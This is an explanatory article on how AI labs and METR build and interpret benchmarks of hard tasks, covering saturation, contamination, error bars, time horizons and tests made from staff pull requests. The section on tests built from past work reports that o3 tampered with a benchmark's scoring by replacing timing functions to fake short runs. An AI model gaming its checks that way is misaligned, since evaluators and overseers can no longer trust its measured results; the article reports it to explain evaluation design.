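# How AI labs build stable internal tests of hard tasks, and what rising scores predict

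## What an internal benchmark is and how its scores work

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for grading attempts at them. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it completes correctly. Universities, companies and independent groups publish many benchmarks that anyone can run, but the companies that build the most capable models also build internal benchmarks, which they keep wholly or partly private. Outsiders see only the results that a company chooses to report. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the success rate of the company's model Claude on the most open-ended coding work staff gave it reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

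A rise like that may mean that Claude has become much better at the work. It may also mean that staff have started giving it different work, that the grading has become more lenient, or that chance has moved a rate based on few cases. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how labs build their tests and a little arithmetic.

### Why labs build their own tests

Public benchmarks eventually stop being useful, usually because of saturation, which means that models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how this happened to MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test came out, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting MMLU scores. The practical maximum was about 93%,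 because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common saturation is. For each of 60 benchmarks, they divided the score gap between the best and fifth-best models by the gap's standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is that ratio. It equals 1 when the models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. The index was 0.7 or above for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, meaning that the top five models scored within about 0.6 standard errors of one another.

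That count deserves less weight than the ranking of the benchmarks, because it depends heavily on how the researchers computed the error. They used the square root of each test's size, so 500 tasks counted as about 22. When they used the full size instead, fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same band, but the ranking barely changed. Larger test sets and expert-curated ones saturated less. Privacy made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to support a firm conclusion.

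Keeping a benchmark private helps with contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. For each report, a model must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the set in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that every frontier model the company checked could reproduce the original human fix, or word-for-word details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Engineers also audited 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, mostly because the tests rejected correct fixes. A model that had not seen the tasks or answers in training would therefore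 struggle to score much above 84% on the full set, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

Answers can also leak during the test, when an agent finds the published fix in a project's history or on the web. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, blocked those routes and reran a multilingual version of SWE-bench. Claude Opus 4.8 Max's score fell by 9.1 points, while Opus 4.6's fell by less than one. Cursor gives this as one reason to prefer tests built from unpublished code.

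Labs also want early warning of dangerous abilities. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, argued that many risks from AI cannot be observed yet but could emerge quickly, so waiting for a rigorous understanding of them may mean waiting too long. OpenAI tracks and forecasts coding ability as part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on August 7, 2026, the company confined the model Astra to higher-security research environments under this policy because of preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Such evidence has to come from tests that the newest models still partly fail.

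### What "hard" can mean

A task can be hard because it takes a skilled person a long time, because models rarely solve it, or because nobody has spelled out what a solution would look like. Tasks often have one of these properties without the others. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, orders tasks by how long they take people and uses this to estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it predicts the model will succeed half the time. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that the same method gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software work. METR put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. It also cited an OpenAI finding that the price of a paid software job, which should track the hours an engineer would need, did not correlate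 with the model's success.

A task that models rarely solve may be broken rather than hard. The audit of SWE-bench Verified examined tasks that a strong model often failed, and more than half of them were broken. Selecting tasks because the current model fails them also inflates the next model's gain. Some of those failures were bad luck, so the next model will pass a few of the tasks even if it is no better.

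Anthropic uses "open-ended" in the last of these senses, for problems that lack a clear specification and whose solution the engineer cannot picture in advance. Much real work is hard in this way, and such work is the hardest to grade because it often has no answer key.

### Fixed task sets and usage-based rates

In a fixed task set, such as SWE-bench Verified, every model attempts the same tasks under the same grading. A usage-based success rate is the share of real work sessions that a judge counts as successful, and the tasks change from month to month. Anthropic's 76% is a usage-based rate. Its judge is a Claude model, which counts a session as successful if the coding agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. OpenAI uses an automated classifier to compute similar rates for its researchers' requests, leaving out sessions whose outcome was uncertain.

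Usage-based rates are useful because they cover tasks that somebody needed done, the tasks rarely have a published answer for a model to memorise, and new ones keep arriving. But a change in which tasks people attempt, called task mix shift, can move the rate even when the model's ability stays the same. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of simple requests and 40% of difficult ones. Its rate is 65% if staff send equal numbers of each, but 80% if they send four simple requests for every difficult one.

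The mix of tasks does shift this much in practice. In a study of people using its coding tool, Anthropic found that the share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half in seven months. The bias can go in either direction. People who come to trust an agent may give it harder work, and the rate then understates the improvement. Both companies sort sessions by difficulty, which removes part of the problem if the sorting stays consistent.

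### What has to stay the same

A fixed task set avoids the problem of a changing mix, but its scores are comparable over time only if the tasks, grading, tools, computing allowance and number of attempts all stay the same. Often, at least one of them changes.

Even the set of tasks can differ between reports of the same benchmark. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure trouble, according to a review of benchmarking problems by Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently. Epoch AI's own results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, uses 484. Grading matters more than these differences in tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents' measured performance drops substantially when graders assess the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

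For agents, the scaffold may affect scores most. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and runs it as an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Epoch significantly upgraded its own scaffold in February 2026, so a difference between its scores from before and after that date can come from the scaffold as well as the model.

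The computing allowance has a subtler effect on scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), engineers ran one Claude model on the same command-line tasks under six limits on computing resources such as memory. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Up to about three times the recommended allowance, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes, and scores changed no more than they would by chance. Beyond that, the test became easier because the agent could solve tasks with methods that need more resources, such as installing large software packages.

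A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets at each task and how those attempts are counted. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran an open coding model called DeepSWE-preview ten times on the full SWE-bench Verified set. On a single attempt, it solved 34.4% of tasks on average. With five attempts per task, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. A lab that switches from single-attempt scores to counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds can therefore report an 18.5-point gain when the model hasn't improved.

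### Percentage points and log-odds

Suppose all of these conditions hold and a score rises by ten points. How large an improvement that is depends on where it starts. Percentages stop at 0 and 100, so researchers who want to compare steps or extend a trend often convert a success rate p into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

log-odds(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

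| Success rate | Failures per 100 tasks | Odds of success | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 1 to 1 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 40 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 89% | 11 | 8.1 to 1 | 2.09 |
| 99% | 1 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

On a log-odds scale, going from 50% to 60% is a step of 0.41, while going from 89% to 99% is a step of 2.50, about six times as large. The second step is larger because it removes ten out of every eleven failures, whereas the first removes a fifth.

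The log-odds scale is a convention, and equal steps on it don't necessarily represent equal gains in ability. Near the top, a single task can change the score a lot. On a test of 100 tasks, moving from 98 correct to 99 adds 0.70 to the log-odds, more than moving from 50 to 60. Broken tasks also limit the score. If 5% of the tasks are broken, a perfect model scores 95%, or 2.94 in log-odds, and progress appears to stop there.

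### How far chance can move a score

Few organisations can afford large sets of hard tasks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites a legal benchmark of 510 contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to label. It also notes that specialised and proprietary tests often contain only tens to hundreds of examples. At that size, a score depends a great deal on which tasks happened to be chosen.

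Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The quantity of interest is the score over the whole pool, and the standard error of a success rate p measured on n tasks is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A 95% margin of error extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured success rate. If a model succeeds on half of 14 tasks, the margin is about 26 points, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%. With 100 tasks at the same success rate, the margin is about 10 points, and halving that would take 400 tasks.

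Bowyer and colleagues stress that the formula is flawed for small sets. If a model gets all 14 tasks right, p = 1 and the computed error is zero, even though the model could still fail on other tasks. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which in this case runs from 78% to 100%.

Two models can be compared more precisely when they attempt the same tasks. If each scores about 50% on a separate sample of 100 tasks, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, because it combines the errors in both scores. If they attempt the same 100 tasks, Miller advises comparing them task by task, because models tend to succeed on the same tasks. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, this reduces the margin to about 10 points. Usage-based rates cannot be compared this way, since no two models face the same work.

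Running each task many times only partly makes up for having few tasks. A score's error comes from both the choice of tasks and chance variation between attempts at the same task, and repeats reduce only the second. In Miller's worked example, where the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, attempts account for two thirds of the variance and the choice of tasks for one third, so a third of the variance would remain however many times each task was run. For the 14-task test, unlimited repeats would cut the margin of error from 26 points to 15, the same as a single attempt at each of 42 tasks.

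The gain from repeating runs can be even smaller with strong current models. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of how fast AI agents operate a computer, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same 50 tasks five times. The model completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs, and six in none. The margin of error is about 9.0 points, compared with 9.3 for a single run, so the four extra runs barely reduced it. Treating the 250 results as independent would wrongly give a margin of about 4 points.

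Repeated runs are still useful when the question is about these particular tasks, such as whether a new version does better on them than the old one. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores from single runs of the same agent on the same 500 tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, enough to make an unchanged agent appear to improve slightly.

Adding tasks also helps less if the new ones resemble the old ones. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small mathematics model on school problems generated from templates. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. Given the similarity Qiu measured, the standard formula for clustered samples implies that 100 problems from 10 templates carry about as much information as 13 independent ones.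 Coding tasks from the same project resemble each other far less, so 40 tasks from two SWE-bench repositories were worth about 26 drawn at random.

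## METR's suite of timed tasks and its ceiling

The best-documented suite of hard tasks comes from METR, an outside evaluator that measures time horizons and a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, private philanthropies supply most of its funding, while the major AI companies give it free computing credits, but no money, in exchange for help testing their models. OpenAI and Anthropic compete over their time horizons, and METR has worked with both, and with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, on trial risk assessments. Like the labs, METR keeps some of its tasks private, but it publishes its analysis code and data, which several outsiders have used to check its conclusions.

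### Timing people and scoring models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) described the first version of the suite, which had 170 tasks. Most of the longer ones came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take a person between one minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. The researchers also wrote 66 single-step tasks lasting 1 to 30 seconds to measure models from before 2023.

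One of the shortest tasks, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writing a script to do it, takes about an hour. The goal of one eight-hour task is a 30-fold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies.

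METR measures how long a task takes by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. METR then sets the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For two attempts, this is the square root of the product of their times, so one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. In the first version, people made 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks and succeeded in 286. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so it estimated them.

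The people METR hires are new to each task, which slows them down. On real issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained it. The AI agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A two-hour task in METR's suite is therefore one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. If the same ratio held, someone who knew the project well would need 7 to 24 minutes.

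METR scores each attempt by a model as a pass or a fail. For tasks scored on a continuous scale, it bases the pass mark on human performance. For RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. After trying out scaffolds on a small separate set of tasks, METR now runs each model six times on every task. It then uses AI models, keyword searches and human reviewers to look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

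### From passes and failures to a time horizon

METR's calculation assumes that a model's log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises:

log-odds(p) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time for the task. METR fits the other two numbers, h and β, separately for each model, choosing the values that best match its passes and failures. Solving for p gives an S-shaped curve called a logistic function:

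p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The log-odds are 0 at a 50% success rate, which happens only when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The log-odds fall by the slope β each time the task length doubles. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size to stop a large family of similar tasks from dominating the fit.

Rearranging the first equation gives the horizon for any other success rate q:

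log₂ t = log₂ h − log-odds(q) / β

At an 80% success rate, the odds of success are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are 1.39. If β were 1, the 50% horizon would be 2.6 times as long as the 80% horizon. A smaller β would widen this gap.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is very wide for Claude Opus 4.5. METR first estimated them at 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. The log-odds of success fall by 1.39 over the 3.42 doublings between the two, so β is about 0.41. This means each doubling of task length cuts the model's odds of success by about a third.

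| Human time for the task | Success rate the curve predicts for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour 12 minutes | 69% |
| 2 hours 25 minutes | 60% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 40% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 31% |

The slope is shallow because human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. When failures are scattered like this across short and long tasks, the curve is flatter. For the earlier models that Kwa and colleagues studied, the 80% horizon was between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon.

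The 80% horizon is also less independent than it seems, because both horizons come from one curve with two adjustable numbers. If a model starts to pass a few ten-hour tasks, its curve flattens, which can lower its 80% horizon even if it does as well as before on short tasks. In *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, a discussion of the Opus 4.5 result on LessWrong, one participant suspected that the model's 80% horizon of 27 minutes was slightly too low and guessed 29.

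Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar, since unreliability is the main problem with generative AI. METR can answer this only in part, because it does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Nor can the 99% horizon be reliably read off the existing curve, which puts it at about seven seconds for Opus 4.5. That is hard to believe of a model that can often complete an hour's programming. But the choice between 50% and 80% makes little difference to the measured rate of progress. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days.

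### How new tasks changed the trend

To estimate the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the number of doublings per day, so its inverse is the doubling time in days. Using models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

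In January 2026, METR released a revised suite called Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the instructions or human times of 53 others. The tasks it removed or changed mostly had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes. It also replaced its own testing software with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It then produced new estimates for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before.

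| Model | 50% horizon, old suite (minutes) | 50% horizon, new suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Nearly all of these changes were within the old margins of error. But the oldest models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, which made the trend line steeper. Between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, released 986 days apart, the horizon grew from 5.4 to 289 minutes on the old suite, or one doubling every 172 days. On the new suite, it grew from 3.5 to 320 minutes between the same two models, or one doubling every 151 days.

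For models released since 2023, METR revised its estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth from 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. The figure for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the early part of that trend could not change.

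The new software explains little of this. On the new tasks, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

The new doubling time of 131 days falls inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR points out that this is less reassuring than it seems. The interval describes how the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share 155 tasks, so their results should be closer together. METR left 102 of those tasks unchanged. These could serve as anchor tasks, which stay the same across versions so that old and new scores can be compared. A trend computed from these tasks alone would show how much of the apparent speed-up came from the new and edited ones.

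METR made a smaller revision in March 2026, correcting a mistake in its regularisation, a part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme curves. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, this cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

### Running out of long tasks

The January revision also raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals around the estimates for strong models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others. *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes an eight-hour limit on the human attempts, which would explain why so few of the long tasks have measured times.

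Within weeks, the longer suite was also nearly saturated, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but Lee reports that the interval around that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, that range covers 16 months of progress.

The interval is so wide because METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it, and the suite has few tasks hard enough to fall above it. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, METR can tell that its horizon is at least a certain length, but not much about how much longer it could be. METR calculates its intervals by randomly resampling the tasks and runs thousands of times and refitting the curve each time. When a model fails only a few long tasks, some of these samples leave out most of those failures, and the fitted horizon comes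 out much longer.

In May 2026 METR reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55 hours). It added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. The interval for Mythos is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but it doesn't account for errors in the human times, which for tasks of that length were mostly guesses by experts.

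Marcus argues that Mythos had exhausted the suite only at the 50% level and that plenty of room remained at 80%. He is partly right, since the 80% horizon falls at a length where METR has more tasks. However, the same curve determines both horizons, so having too few failures on long tasks also makes the 80% figure less certain.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues more broadly that the suite cannot separate models whose abilities plainly differ. Its example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after GPT-4 and was clearly better, yet the two models' intervals overlap substantially. This overstates the problem, because two models can differ clearly even when their separate intervals overlap. The models attempt the same tasks, and Kwa and colleagues note that their errors are highly correlated. The correlation helps with ranking models and tracking trends, but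 not with estimating how long a task Opus 4.6 or Mythos could handle.

### What longer tasks cost

Adding longer tasks would raise the suite's ceiling, but timing people on them is expensive. Getting two human times for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, compared with 2,529 hours for all the human attempts behind the first suite. The real total would be higher because some attempts fail. About half of the attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks failed, and if failures were equally common here and took as long as successes, the total would be about 6,200 hours. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has assumed elsewhere for skilled technical work, even the minimum of 3,200 hours would cost $480,000. A successful model could then saturate the new tasks within a year.

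METR has also tried a measure without a pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget and the human is cheaper above it. METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where further speedups can usually be found. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement.

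Six AI models then started from an already fast version, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real speedups of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The human cost is very uncertain because METR based it on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort involved. The measure avoids a ceiling, but so far it covers only one problem.

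METR's latest revision extends the time-horizon suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than anything in the original suite, though METR estimated those times. The exponential trend continued. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

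That is about 110 days, compared with 131 in January for models released since 2023. METR changed the tasks again, so the difference alone is not evidence that progress sped up.

The update also includes tasks that depend on judgment, and models did much worse on these. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

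### Whether human time is a good yardstick

METR's time horizons depend on how long its tasks take humans, and its calculation treats those times as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis including the uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

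The trend is less sensitive than the horizons to errors in the human times because it is fitted on a logarithmic scale. If every recorded time were half what it should be, each model's true horizon would be twice the published figure, and every point on the chart would move up by one doubling. The line's slope would stay the same, and so would the doubling time. The trend changes only if the error is proportionally larger for some task lengths than for others.

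ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR used stronger people for harder tasks. If it did, it would have underestimated how long the hard tasks take, and horizons would really have grown faster than the chart shows. Errors that vary with task length can greatly change the measured doubling time. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own suite for models from 2024. They suspect the difference comes from SWE-bench Verified's time labels, which are for engineers who already know the code and may understate how long newcomers need for the easier problems. If only the easier problems have times that are too short, the range of task lengths looks wider than it is, and models appear to cover more doublings.

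Even with accurate times, each doubling would not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the log of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

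The leading models crossed that flat stretch between 2023, when GPT-4 scored under 4 minutes on the revised suite, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. Some of the rapid growth in those two years may therefore come from the scale. The scale can't explain the growth since then, from one hour to 16 or more, because Fithian found a nearly straight line above 30 minutes.

### Whether the tasks resemble real work

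In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are so contrived that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Witkin draws much of this argument from METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program scores every result, which rules out most work that calls for judgment. The tasks involve no other people or agents, and limits on resources and penalties for mistakes are rare. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of its peers.

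An unrepresentative group would mostly shift all the horizons together, so the objection counts more against "16 hours" than against the doubling time. On realism, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner ones. This evidence is useful but limited, because even the messiest tasks were scored automatically, and such scoring can miss problems. According to a March 2026 summary in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing SWE-bench Verified fixes written by recent AI agents.

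Labs might also raise their scores by training on similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that when METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, and most were cybersecurity contests. HCAST's public documentation describes each task's topic, so a lab could train a model on cybersecurity contests and lengthen its horizon considerably without improving it much at anything else. METR runs its private tasks only through providers that retain no data, which protects the tasks themselves but doesn't stop a lab from training on similar ones. The larger suite reduces the weight of any one topic, and comparing results with those on other kinds of work is another check.

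METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared time horizons using benchmarks for activities such as self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it cautioned that much of the data was weaker than its own. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Training on cybersecurity contests can't easily explain growth in many domains at once. But a 16-hour horizon on METR's suite is weak evidence of what a model can do in another field.

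A model's time horizon on METR's tasks may not indicate what it can do inside an AI company. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released on their staff's use of AI. Naam estimated that models succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

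Naam extrapolated those estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score; METR did not measure them. The two sides may also be counting different people's time, since a company's researchers know their own projects and METR's contractors are new to the code. If contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as staff at OpenAI, as they did on METR's code, the 33-fold gap would shrink to between 2- and 7-fold.

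## Test sets built from an organisation's own past work

An organisation can build a test from work its own staff have already finished. METR has to hire people to attempt its tasks before it can tell how hard they are, and those people are usually new to the code. Using past work avoids both problems, because people who knew the project have already done the tasks. The organisation also needed the work done, and it already has an accepted solution. A score on such a test is fairly direct evidence of whether a model could do part of those employees' jobs.

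### Turning finished work into a test

One example is OpenAI's test based on its employees' pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that an engineer proposes and colleagues review before adding them to a program. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), a safety report on two models released in April 2025, describes how OpenAI turns a pull request into a task. OpenAI restores the code to its state before the employee's change, and a person writes a prompt describing what the change should do. An AI agent then edits the code with Python and command-line tools. The attempt succeeds only if the edited code passes every one of a set of tests that the agent has never seen.

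The tests have to stay out of the agent's reach because some models cheat. When METR evaluated o3 before its release, the model successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts at a task to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip. For example, it replaced the timing functions with ones that recorded an implausibly short run.

When the work is a decision, a program cannot test it in this way, but a grader can compare the model's choice with the one on record. OpenAI does this in part of SWE-Lancer, its benchmark of freelance software jobs. The model has to pick the best of several proposals for fixing a problem, taken from the original discussion. This grading is easy and consistent, but it relies on the original choice being right, which is doubtful when two proposals were about equally good.

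OpenAI has also used old conversations to predict how a new model will behave. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company took users' conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, and had the new model write its own final reply to each. Software then labelled the replies for behaviour relevant to safety. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* warns that the estimates apply to one point in time, because both users' conversations and the company's processing change. Recreating the original conditions faithfully is also difficult. The same problems affect tests of ability, since a task from two years ago may depend on software, data or colleagues' knowledge that has since disappeared.

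Restoring the code restores only part of the problem. Whoever writes the prompt already knows which change solved it, and so can leave out the dead ends that took up much of the original engineer's time. In many cases the hard part was noticing that something was wrong or deciding that it was worth fixing, and a model given the prompt does not have to do either. These test sets also contain only problems that somebody solved. A research team's abandoned projects are left out because they have no accepted answer to grade against, although they may be where a more capable researcher would help most.

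Unpublished work offers good protection against contamination. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), on a model that searches the web, distinguishes tests with some exposure on the internet from those that OpenAI or a contractor wrote and never published. OpenAI considers the unpublished tests free of contamination even when the model can browse. It still ran the pull-request test without browsing in April, because an agent with web access might have leaked the company's code. If a lab trains models on its own code, keeping the test off the internet isn't enough, and the lab also has to keep the solutions out of that training data.

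### OpenAI's interview questions and pull requests

OpenAI used these tests to judge whether its models were becoming able to speed up AI research, one of the risks its Preparedness Framework covers. A model reaches the framework's "High" level for this risk if it is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career assistant. The company reported on two kinds of test, one based on its own job interviews and the other on its own pull requests.

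| Test | Number of tasks | Results in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research-engineer interview, multiple choice | 97 | All models since o1 scored about the same |
| Research-engineer interview, coding | 18 | o3 and o4-mini had near-perfect scores |
| Pull requests by OpenAI staff | Not stated | o3 44%, o4-mini 39% |

The interview questions came from the bank that OpenAI uses to hire research engineers. By April 2025, OpenAI described the coding part as apparently saturated. Its scores had been imprecise even before that, because it had only 18 questions. Each question was worth 5.6 percentage points, and even a perfect score was compatible with a true success rate as low as 82%, by the 95% Wilson interval.

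The models answered the interview questions almost perfectly, but OpenAI did not conclude that they could work as research engineers. The questions take about an hour, while the company estimates that real machine learning research takes between a month and more than a year. Employers can use short interviews because a person who answers well usually has other abilities that the interview does not test. There is no reason to expect this of a language model, which may have practised thousands of similar puzzles without ever running a project.

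The pull-request test was harder and closer to the job, and o3's score of 44% still left room for improvement. Progress on it is hard to trace, though, because OpenAI changed the grading partway through. Starting with o3-mini, the company corrected a fault that had marked some of the tasks wrongly, but it did not rerun the older models. The GPT-4o and o1 scores it printed beside o3's came from earlier system cards, and OpenAI estimated that the correction would have added one to five points to them. Subtracting one of those old scores from o3's 44% may therefore overstate the gain by up to five points.

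OpenAI handled a later correction to SWE-Lancer better. In July 2025 it released a new version of the benchmark that fixed several faults and no longer needed an internet connection, which had been a major source of variation in the results. It then updated all the SWE-Lancer results in the April card. This takes computing time and is possible only while the old models are still available, but it keeps old and new scores comparable.

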